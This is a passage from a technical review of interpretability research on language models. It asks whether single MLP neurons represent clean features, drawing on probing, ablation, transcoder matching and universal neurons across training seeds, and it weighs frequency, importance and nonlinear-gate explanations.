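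The second kind was context features, which describe a whole stretch of text, such as its language. Gurnee and colleagues had predicted that these would get their own neurons, because they seemed important enough to justify avoiding interference. They found good candidates mostly in middle layers, including neurons for French, Go code and US patents. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

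The probes for context used activations averaged over each passage, so a neuron for French *nouns* could have passed as a neuron for French. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also checked activations token by token. The candidates generally passed this check, but many code neurons did not activate on comments, and the French neuron activated on French names in other languages. They call these neurons seemingly monosemantic and say that proving they are monosemantic is extremely difficult, mainly because rare extra meanings are hard to rule out.

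*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) drops the assumption that a language neuron belongs to one language. It compares a neuron's whole activation distribution across languages, splits the languages into the two groups whose activations overlap least, and takes the smaller group as the neuron's set of candidate languages.

### Larger models

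On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons, but the trend varied by feature. Features for programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those for phrases and parts of speech changed little. Some plain-text features were most concentrated in the smallest models.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that two opposing processes occur as models grow. A larger model can dedicate neurons to features that a smaller one represents poorly or not at all. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones, such as by replacing one neuron for capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons, even though each neuron had become more specific. All seven models came from one family, so these trends may not hold in others.

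### Removing the neuron

Ablation tests whether the model uses a neuron by fixing its activation at zero or at an average value and measuring the change in loss. In the smallest Pythia model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. That model has about 43 times as many neurons, and presumably other neurons also carry information about French. As with the sentiment unit, a small effect from deleting one neuron does not show that the feature is unimportant.

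Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed German neurons through the training of the smallest model in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. At some point in training, 229 neurons each separated German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most had no noticeable effect on the loss when removed, and many soon stopped detecting German. The model therefore relies on far fewer neurons than pass a one-neuron probe.

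Removing one neuron from the finished model did raise the loss on German text, by over 10%. That neuron's F1 score for detecting German had reached 0.9 by the 13th saved checkpoint and eventually rose to 0.97, yet removing it at the 20th checkpoint raised the loss by only 0.4%. It was a good German detector long before the model depended on it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a neuron becomes clean *because* removing it would greatly increase the loss, although detecting German may have been useful from the start and other neurons may have compensated when this one was removed.

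In the finished model, the neuron directly raised the scores of common German tokens and allowed later neurons to recognise particular German three-token sequences. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this second role reduces interference, since similar patterns in English can no longer activate a neuron that recognises a German phrase. If so, a clean context neuron may let phrases share neurons with less interference.

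### Which explanations fit the contrast?

The contrast between phrases and contexts fits both frequency and importance as explanations, but it can't separate them, because context features have more of both. A French feature is active on nearly every token of a French text and helps to predict each one, while a "social security" feature is active on a single token and helps with only a few predictions. The tested phrases came from the thousand most common two-word combinations in the sample, so even common phrases shared neurons. French and Go code are rare in Pythia's mostly English training text, so they are frequent only compared with a single phrase.

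Both kinds of feature need a nonlinear gate, so that need does not explain the difference between them. A phrase neuron has to fire only when both words are present, and a context neuron has to turn many weak clues into a nearly yes-or-no output. The need for a gate may help explain why Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons for prefixes and suffixes. They suggest that the token's initial vector already contains this information, so no layer has to compute it. However, some models concentrated other single-token properties, such as capitalisation, in a few neurons.

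Two other differences could explain the contrast even if frequency and importance played no role. First, two different two-word phrases can't end on the same token, so they can share a neuron without ever being active together. This is the $q = 0$ case of the two-feature example, where sharing does no harm. Languages also largely exclude one another, but a language occurs together with many other features, such as topic and grammar. Second, a phrase is either present or absent, while evidence for French builds up gradually. A threshold can remove weak interference from a phrase neuron, but on a context neuron it might also remove weak evidence for the feature.

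Gurnee and colleagues also chose the features before looking for neurons, so their results cannot show what proportion of clean neurons represent contexts, or how many represent features nobody thought to test. Measuring either requires starting from the neurons, as later studies did when they matched individual neurons to transcoder units or to neurons in models trained from other random seeds.

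## Are the features that match single neurons the frequent ones?

Transcoders let researchers compare neurons with a large set of features that nobody chose in advance. Common features may get their own neurons because sharing would make them interfere with other features too often. If so, the features that match single neurons should be active more often than the rest.

### Matching transcoder units to neurons

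The transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) imitate an MLP layer with a single wide layer of ReLU units, and a penalty keeps most of the units silent:

$$\mathrm{TC}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i+b,\qquad f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x+c_i).$$

The encoder $e_i$ determines when unit $i$ is active, and the decoder $d_i$ is the vector that the unit adds to the output. Some versions keep only the $k$ most active units on each token instead of using a penalty.

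This objective does not refer to individual neurons, but training can still produce copies of them. An early blog post, *Sparse MLP Distillation*, found that some units of such a network imitated single neurons in the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied these copies, which they call neuron features, in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

They compare directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Since a gated neuron responds to one input direction when positive and another when negative, it offers two targets:

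$$(w_{\text{in}}+w_{\text{gate}},\; w_{\text{out}})\quad\text{and}\quad(w_{\text{in}}-w_{\text{gate}},\;-w_{\text{out}}).$$

A unit is a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron's weights. Such matches are very unlikely to be accidental. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions and 20,480 targets per layer, so a random direction's best match would have a cosine of only about 0.08. But a vector that matches at 0.7 is far from a perfect copy, since about half of its squared length lies in other directions.

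The unit's activations usually match the neuron's too. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with AUC, which here is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the unit fires than on a random token where the unit doesn't. The median was at least 0.977. The unit typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it mostly fires on the neuron's stronger activations.

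### Which layers and models have the most matches?

In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the transcoder's activations in the earliest layers and over half from the middle onwards. The other models vary more. Averaged over the second half of the layers, the share ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. In two transcoders, the share is higher in the first half of the layers than in the second.

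Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. This would be consistent with the phrase neurons Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers.

Neuron features also seem to become more common as models grow. The table covers four Gemma 3 models whose transcoders all have about 262,000 units. Its second column gives the number of targets, two per neuron, divided by the number of units.

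| Model | Targets, as share of units | Neuron features, as share of units (later half) | Share of activations (later half) | Share of activations (one layer, two-thirds of the way through) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.3% | 3.6% | 48% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 7.8% | 7.2% | 53% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 11.7% | 10.7% | 43% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 16.4% | 17.7% | 55% | 82.8% |

The share of units that are neuron features rises about as fast as the number of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski give the same explanation, that larger models have more neurons to copy while the transcoders stay the same width. The share of activations rises steadily only at the single layer in the last column, where they used the looser threshold of 0.6. In the 27B model, about 97,000 units pass the threshold at that layer, but there are only 43,000 targets, so many units must share a target.

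Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had 32,000 units, 9,800 in one had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million units, 22,000 had a match, including 10,500 neuron features. At both widths, over 90% of neuron features had a match, while most other units did not. Many of these other units had stayed close to their random starting directions.

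This result depends on how the transcoder is trained. With an activation rule called JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero, about 67,000 of 262,000 units recurred, and at most 13,000 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain what the other recurring units represent. Both transcoders in each pair also imitated the same language model, so the comparison does not show whether the same features would get their own neurons in a retrained model.

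Neuron features also account for most of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's Jacobian, the matrix describing how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. Each active unit contributes $d_ie_i^\top$ to the transcoder's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the sum over all active units had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's Jacobian. Neuron features alone matched it equally well, but the other units reached only about 0.05.

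Part of this follows from the definition. The layer's Jacobian is a sum of such matrices, one per neuron, so a unit that copies a neuron's weights also copies its term. The other units' low scores are more informative, because these units help reproduce the layer's output but not how the layer responds to small changes in its input.

### Are the matched neurons clean?

A unit that copies a polysemantic neuron can be polysemantic too. One neuron in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B fires on "red", "transparent", "display" and "redirect", among other words. The matching unit in a public transcoder also fires on both "red" and "transparent". A different transcoder had two units that fired only on "red", whose decoders were close to weighted sums of four neurons' output weights.

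Neurons look about as clean as transcoder units only at their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which of the two units a further excerpt activated. The excerpts came either from the strongest activations or from ten equal slices of the activation range. A good score does not prove that a neuron is clean, because a neuron with two meanings can pass if its ten excerpts include both.

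In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for several meanings within single neurons. They took 50 random neurons from layer 22 and sorted up to 4,096 of each neuron's strongest activations into clusters. They then showed a language model examples from two of a neuron's clusters and asked it which cluster a new example belonged to. It was right about 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some clusters may be parts of one theme, like knives and forks for a cutlery neuron, but the result suggests that few of these neurons have just one narrow meaning.

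Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether neurons look better if one ignores their weak activations. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs a set of activations from those same activations. Ye and colleagues treated each neuron as a feature and, in one version, kept only the ten most active neurons on each token. A language model then described each feature and used the description to predict when it would be active. These are the scores for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, with one author's judgement of 50 random features of each kind:

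| Features | Automated score | Judged uninterpretable |
|---|---|---|
| All neuron activations | 0.710 | 36 of 50 |
| Ten most active neurons per token | 0.772 | 32 of 50 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.782 | 35 of 50 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 23 of 50 |

Keeping only the strongest activations nearly closes the gap in the automated score. However, a layer with random weights scored 0.679, so the score is poor at distinguishing learned features from arbitrary ones. Without knowing where each feature came from, the author could interpret more than half of the transcoder's units but only about a third of the neurons.

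Other comparisons favour learned units more clearly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first published in 2024, compared 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the features significantly more interpretable. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), which studied how models recall facts, found that its learned features scored about four times as high as neurons on interpretability. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) found that transcoder units were even more interpretable than sparse autoencoder units. How well neurons compare seems to depend partly on whether a study counts their weaker activations.

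Ye and colleagues also matched neurons to transcoder units, but compared only their output weights. At a strict threshold of 0.9, 527 of 9,216 neurons (5.7%) had a match. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matches for 56% of neurons at the same threshold, even with their narrowest transcoder. However, they used a different model and layer, and that transcoder was twice as wide as the one Ye and colleagues used. They also counted matches to a neuron's negative side, which Ye and colleagues did not.

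Ye and colleagues found a clear pattern in 23 of 50 strictly matched features, but in only 9 of 50 neurons with no similar unit. A match is therefore some evidence that a neuron has a clear pattern, although more than half of the matched sample had none.

### What small circuits show about single neurons

Even if a model performs a task with only a few neurons, each of them may not have one clear role. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of neurons, called circuits, that perform subject-verb agreement. An example of the task is continuing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has".

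They ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the difference $m$ between the logits of the right and wrong verbs. They kept the highest-ranked neurons, the circuit $C$, and fixed every other neuron at its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the whole model favours the right verb by 4 logits, the circuit by 3.8 and the fully averaged model by 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed the circuit from the model and checked that the preference for the right verb disappeared.

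About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. A neuron counts toward the 200 once for each token position where the circuit uses it. The best ranking method replaced the model's nonlinear functions with linear approximations for each input, so one backward pass could estimate every neuron's contribution. With this method, neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

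Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons. In their initial comparison, which used an older ranking method, these circuits had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons, even though the model has fewer than a third as many output coordinates as neurons. The researchers attribute the difference to the elementwise activation function, which makes the neurons a privileged basis. If the features that the task uses lay at arbitrary angles to the neurons, their effects would spread over many more neurons. The result therefore supports the part of the nonlinear-gate explanation that concerns alignment with the neuron axes.

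The neurons in a small circuit can be shared with other features. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's fourth-power network, every feature had a small circuit, but no neuron was dedicated. Similarly, a neuron in the agreement circuit could respond to both plural nouns and chess openings. The test sentences would not reveal the response to chess openings because none of them is about chess.

A language model wrote descriptions of the neurons in the circuit. Some fit the task well, such as the description of a neuron that fires on plural nouns in several languages. But one of the most important neurons at the subject noun has a description that mentions chemical production processes for positive activations and French verb forms for negative ones. The descriptions may be wrong, but they give little reason to think that every neuron in the circuit represents a single concept. *Constructing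 Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) also finds that models represent concepts by adding groups of neurons together, and that the same neurons contribute to several concepts.

Arora and colleagues then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They excluded 12 neurons that were always active, traced a circuit of 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. One neuron seemed to help the model name a capital. For most of 50 such questions, changing its activation could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. So a single neuron can have a large and predictable effect on one task, even if it does something else in other text.

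### Phrases, line positions and sums

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested particular features, using 113 classification tasks. In every model they tried, the best single neuron did better on average than the best single transcoder unit. The tasks where the transcoder did better consistently involved two-word phrases, so they tested 1,500 more phrases in the first six layers.

For each phrase, the researchers chose the neuron and the transcoder unit that best detected it, then checked whether each one's strongest activation in a large text sample came from that phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, this was true for 75.6% of the chosen transcoder units and none of the chosen neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%. A second Qwen transcoder detected the phrases about as accurately but reached only 2.6%, so a transcoder's score depends heavily on its training.

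This is what we would expect if rare features share neurons. A phrase needed only 3,000 occurrences in a billion tokens to qualify, or about one in 330,000 tokens. The sample contained 30.9 million different phrases, far more than there are neurons in any layer. But two-word phrases also never occur at the same position as one another, and the test does not separate the effect of this from the effect of rarity.

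The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched more of the phrases, 20.1%. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of each MLP layer into small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. Each layer has about 92,000 neurons, nine times as many as in Gemma 3 4B. The improvement could come from the larger number of neurons, which may let rarer features have their own, or from the routing, which stops most neurons from firing on any given token.

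Other easily described features do match single neurons. When processing text with fixed-width lines, models represent the current position in the line. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined the eight transcoder units that responded most cleanly to a particular range of positions. Seven followed the response of a single neuron, and most of these were also neuron features by their weights. With a looser filter, only 27 of 142 position units across all layers were neuron features.

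The arithmetic case builds on work by Feucht and colleagues, who traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. These neurons respond to numbers in repeating patterns, such as every ten. In one transcoder, 63 of the 87 units that wrote to the same part of the output closely matched these neurons. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

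The addition neurons don't clearly count against the frequency explanation, even though adding two numbers is presumably rare in ordinary text. Feucht and colleagues selected these neurons for their role in addition, and they may have other functions in other text.

### Where the frequency gap comes from

Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neuron features are on average more than ten times as frequent as a transcoder's other units. This looks like direct support for the frequency explanation, but the size of the gap depends on the width of the transcoder. They trained transcoders of five widths on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, each with 64 active units per token. Their counts imply the ratios in the last column:

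| Transcoder units | Neuron features | Share of units | Share of activations | Average frequency relative to other units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 65,000 | 10,200 | 16% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 128,000 | 11,800 | 9% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 5% | 20% | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,500 | 1% | 13% | 13 |

In the narrowest transcoder, neuron features and the other units both fire on about one token in 500. In the widest, neuron features fire on about one token in 1,400 and the others on about one in 19,000. The gap appears because a wider transcoder divides a fixed number of activations among many more units, and almost none of the additional units are neuron features. The language model is the same in every row, so the ratio must depend partly on the transcoder.

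Transcoder training could also create a correlation between how often a feature is active and whether it matches a single neuron. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that if a feature is active with probability $\rho$, the average gradient on its decoder is proportional to $\rho$, so the decoder learns rare features more slowly. If the same holds for transcoders, they will copy frequently active neurons first, and a narrow or undertrained transcoder may never copy rarely active ones.

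The width experiment suggests that this bias is limited in layer 22. When matches were judged by decoders alone, with a threshold of 0.7, the narrowest transcoder matched 78% of the neurons. The share rose to 93% with 256,000 units and stayed there with a million. A transcoder that matches nearly all the neurons can't be strongly biased towards the frequent ones.

The bias is stronger where fewer neurons have a match. In a layer of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a transcoder copied only 25.6% of the neurons, and how often a neuron fired predicted whether it was copied with an AUC of 0.79. When the encoders started out aligned with neurons, the share copied rose to 44.0% and the AUC fell to 0.63. Some neurons had therefore lacked a match only because training had not found one.

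Shabalin and Piotrowski saw a similar preference when they trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate a layer. Even a copy with the same number of neurons matched only 72.6% of the original neurons, and one with an eighth as many matched 0.9%. The best predictor they found of whether a neuron would be matched was its mean squared activation, whose AUC rose from 0.73 in the widest copy to 0.94 in the narrowest. This measure depends on both how often and how strongly a neuron fires, so a neuron that fires rarely can still score highly if its activations are large.

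The 93% match rate also limits what we can learn from the frequency of neuron features. The neurons whose activations split into distinguishable clusters came from this same layer, so if nearly every neuron has a match, many of the matched neurons must be polysemantic. Comparing neuron features with other units therefore does not separate features that have their own neuron from features that share one.

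A better test would compare neurons within one layer to see whether those that fire more often are also cleaner across their whole range of activation. It would also have to account for each neuron's effect on the loss, since frequent features tend to be important too. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not report such a test, and they say they do not fully explain why these features are represented monosemantically. Transcoders tend to copy frequent neurons first, so the cleaner matches that Ye and colleagues found could reflect a link between frequency and clean neurons. But clean neurons may also be easier to copy than mixed ones, however often they fire.

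## Do the same clean neurons return when a model is retrained from another random seed?

Two training runs that differ only in random seed use the same data and loss but start from different weights. How important a feature is, how often it occurs and how much it helps to predict the next token depend mainly on the data. If these factors determine which features get their own neurons, the same features should get them in both runs. If the starting weights determine it, as in the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe, few features should have dedicated neurons in both runs. If each feature had an independent 5% chance of getting a dedicated neuron in each run, a feature that got one in the first run would get one in all of the next four only once in 160,000 cases.

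Retraining reorders the neurons, because renumbering them doesn't change what a layer computes. Neuron 12 in one model may have the same function as neuron 3,051 in another, so researchers have to match neurons by what activates them.

### Matching neurons by their activations

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues ran five copies of GPT2-medium, trained from different seeds, on the same 100 million tokens. For each of the 98,304 neurons in the first copy, they searched every layer of each of the other four copies for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

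The best of nearly 100,000 candidates will have some correlation with almost any neuron, so the raw figure needs a baseline. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copy with random mixtures of those neurons, which is roughly a random rotation of the layer, and repeated the search. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the four other copies:

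$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation with a mixture. If two copies contained the same information at arbitrary angles to their neurons, mixtures would match about as well as neurons, and the excess would be close to zero. A high excess therefore means that the copies contain the same information and both align it with individual neurons.

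Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, and acknowledge that no principle picks out this threshold. They also tested GPT2-small and Pythia-160M:

| Model | Neurons | Universal | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1.23% | 1,250 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% | 460 |
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | 4.16% | 1,530 |

(For GPT2-medium, the paper's own count of 1,253 neurons works out at 1.27%.)

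A universal neuron's correlation with its closest match was, on average, only 0.105 higher in the best-matching copy than in the worst. So a neuron with a close counterpart in one copy usually had one in all four, which luck alone can't explain.

But these percentages are shares of all neurons. To test the role of luck, we need the share of clean neurons that return. If only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT2-medium are clean, nearly all of them may return. If 5% are clean, about three-quarters do not, and luck could decide which features get those neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did not count the clean neurons that had no counterpart.

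The nonlinear-gate explanation predicts that axes recur much less in the residual stream, where no elementwise function acts. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each coordinate of one model's stream to the best single coordinate of another's, before and after a random rotation. The average correlation was 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds matched better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered this by a similar amount. The best rotation the researchers could find matched the models far better than the original axes did.

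The axes of the residual stream therefore recur only slightly more than arbitrary directions. This fits the nonlinear-gate explanation, although an average over all coordinates can't be compared directly with a count of neurons above a threshold. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the small preference comes from the Adam optimizer, or from some coordinates receiving most of their input from a few MLP neurons and so behaving like them.

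### Which features came back

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example for whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation disappears once the label is known. They found these families:

| Family | What activates the neurons | Where they are most common |
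|---|---|---|
| Single token | One word or word piece | First two layers |
| Letter | One letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | A subgroup of the single-token neurons |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | Distance from the start of the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
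| Topic | Medical text, places in Japan, text not in English | Not reported |

Single-token neurons were the most common, and 18 of the 26 letters had a universal neuron. By contrast, the two-word phrases in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* shared their neurons. A token is at least as common as any phrase that contains it, so this difference fits the frequency explanation. However, the tests came from vocabulary lists, a grammar tagger and the labels of the text collection. Features without such labels could have universal neurons that the tests missed.

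A token's initial vector, or embedding, already identifies it, so it is odd that single tokens need neurons too. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons extend the embedding, giving it room for more information. A common word such as "on" often has four tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space precedes it. Some neurons respond to all of these variants and others to only some.

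Another reason is that a neuron's gate can filter out interference between tokens. GPT2-medium has 50,257 token vectors in 1,024 dimensions, so a linear readout along one token's direction also picks up signal from others. A neuron with a high threshold can remove that signal and produce a nearly binary output.

In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens, which fits the output-role explanation.

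### Large weights and few firings

Universal neurons also differ statistically from other neurons in the same layer. They have larger weights. Their input biases are strongly negative, so they fire on fewer tokens. The inputs to their activation functions are usually below zero but occasionally far above it, so the distribution has high skew (a long tail on one side) and high kurtosis. For other neurons, the skew is typically about 0 and the kurtosis about 3, as for a Gaussian.

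Gurnee and colleagues take the large weights as a sign of importance because the models were trained with weight decay. In its simplest form, weight decay adds a penalty of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $w$ contains all of a neuron's weights. Shrinking $w$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ lowers the penalty by about $2\lambda\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert^2$. If training has reached a minimum, the same change must raise the rest of the loss by the same amount, since otherwise shrinking the weights would lower the total loss. Shrinking a neuron's weights by 1% therefore raises the rest of the loss four times as much when their norm is twice as large.

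This supports the importance explanation, with two reservations. First, the argument covers small changes to a neuron, and removing the neuron could have a different effect. Second, most of the neurons with the largest norms fire on the token that marks the start of a text, so large weights don't always go with an informative feature.

The low firing rate of clean neurons is consistent with the frequency explanation, because a shared neuron can fire more often simply by responding to more features. Suppose that one neuron serves a single feature present on 5% of tokens, while another serves ten unrelated features, each present on 1%. The shared neuron fires on nearly 10% of tokens and the clean one on 5%, even though the clean neuron's feature is five times as common as any of the others.

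The firing rates therefore neither support nor refute the frequency explanation. A test would have to compare the frequencies of *features*, including those without a dedicated neuron, which Gurnee and colleagues had no list of. Their results show that frequent firing does not indicate a universal neuron. The neurons that fired on the largest share of tokens were mostly in the first quarter of the layers and had low excess correlations. These neurons' output weights pointed almost opposite to their input weights, so firing removed part of what they had read from the stream.

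### Why would one feature get many neurons?

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the start-of-text token. This duplication looks wasteful if neurons are scarce, because one neuron with larger output weights could apparently do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues offer five possible reasons for it.

The first is that weight decay favors spreading a computation over several neurons. This is doubtful for a ReLU neuron, whose effect depends on the product of its input and output weights. The smallest penalty for a product of 4 is 8, when both weights are 2. Splitting that product evenly between two neurons gives weights of about 1.41 and a penalty of 4 per neuron, again 8 in total. Weight decay therefore favors neither arrangement here, though GPT-2's GELU neurons behave slightly differently near zero.

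Dropout is a second candidate, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful. But in the GPT-2 models it acted on the MLP layer's output, after the neurons' contributions had been added together, so it did not switch off individual neurons. Pythia-160M had no dropout.

The duplicates might also be leftovers that were useful earlier in training. Similarly, Quirke and colleagues found that most of the neurons that could detect German had no noticeable effect on the loss.

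The two remaining reasons are that duplicates share a common feature but each also responds to different rare features, and that duplicates work as an ensemble. If four neurons detect the same feature with independent errors, averaging their outputs halves the typical error. Gurnee and colleagues favour these two reasons because very few of the near-duplicates have nearly identical weights. Some of the single-token duplicates also differ in whether they respond to a token as a whole word, at the start of a word or in the middle of one.

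If the duplicates do have different rare features, they aren't fully clean, but they are consistent with neurons being scarce because each one still represents something the others don't.

### When universal neurons appear, and what happens without them

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT2-small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They compared one model with each of the others at three checkpoints. The table gives the average percentage of neurons that counted as universal under three thresholds for excess correlation:

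| Training steps | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Most universal neurons were in place a quarter of the way through training. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers over 90% were. In the table, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 increases the count almost fivefold.

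When Nandan and colleagues set the universal neurons to zero, the models' predictions changed substantially, most of all for neurons in the first layer. They also report that removing all the other neurons had little effect. This is hard to believe, since those make up about 95% of the neurons in the MLP layers, and the comparison may have used a smaller control group.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They removed the 2,672 neurons of Pythia-160M that had counterparts in GPT-2, about 7% of the model's neurons. As a control, they removed five random samples of other neurons, each the same size and spread over the layers in the same way. Removing the matched neurons harmed the model's predictions far more.

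This is the most direct evidence that recurring neurons are important, but it does not show that importance made them clean. If matched neurons have larger weights, as Gurnee and colleagues found, removing them also removes larger contributions to the residual stream, and the controls did not account for weight norm.

Evidence about frequency comes from models' outputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the next-token probabilities of Pythia models differed between seeds, using five seeds and five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The outputs rapidly became more alike until about step 256, as the models learned overall token frequencies. They then drifted apart until about step 2,000, when the models were starting to use context, and slowly became more alike again in the larger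 models.

By the end of training, the models agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on infrequent tokens than they had before training, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues also ran a regression that included both frequency and part of speech, and it supported both effects.

The data thus seem to constrain a model's behavior on frequent tokens more tightly than on rare ones. If the same holds inside the model, frequent features should also have more predictable neurons. But models with similar outputs can have different neurons. At step 256, the models agreed because they all roughly reproduced the same token frequencies, which many arrangements of neurons can do.

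### Newer and larger models

GPT2-small has a much higher share of universal neurons than GPT2-medium, so Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether the share falls as models grow. Pythia-160M was a counterexample because it has as many neurons as GPT2-small, but its share is close to that of GPT2-medium.

Dravid and colleagues have since tested this on more models with a different rule. They match two neurons if each is the other's most strongly correlated partner, however weak the correlation. With two seeds of each Pythia model, they found:

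| Pythia model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only ten times as many matches. In Pythia-160M, the share of neurons with a match is nearly seven times the 1.26% that Gurnee and colleagues found, mainly because this matching rule has no minimum correlation.

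Training the larger models from several seeds is expensive, so Dravid and colleagues instead compared models from different families: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, with up to about 30 billion parameters. The number of matches again grew more slowly than the number of neurons, roughly in proportion to the neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. When they paired one model's activations with the wrong places in the text, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

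Pythia-160M had 3,156 matches with a copy of itself trained from another seed and 2,672 with a GPT-2 model of similar size, which had a different tokenizer and different training data. If luck in the starting weights and details of training decided most of these matches, changing the model family, tokenizer and data should have removed more of them.

The newest of these families, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024, and the largest pair of models that differed only in their seed had 410 million parameters. The number of neurons that would return in a current frontier model is unknown.

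Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a model based on importance. They rank features so that feature $r$ has importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$: in the neuron that represents it best, this is the variance due to the feature divided by the variance due to everything else. They assume that training maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_r s_r\le\kappa N,$$

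where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner brings diminishing returns. As in the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, the marginal value of more isolation must be equal for all features that get any. This gives

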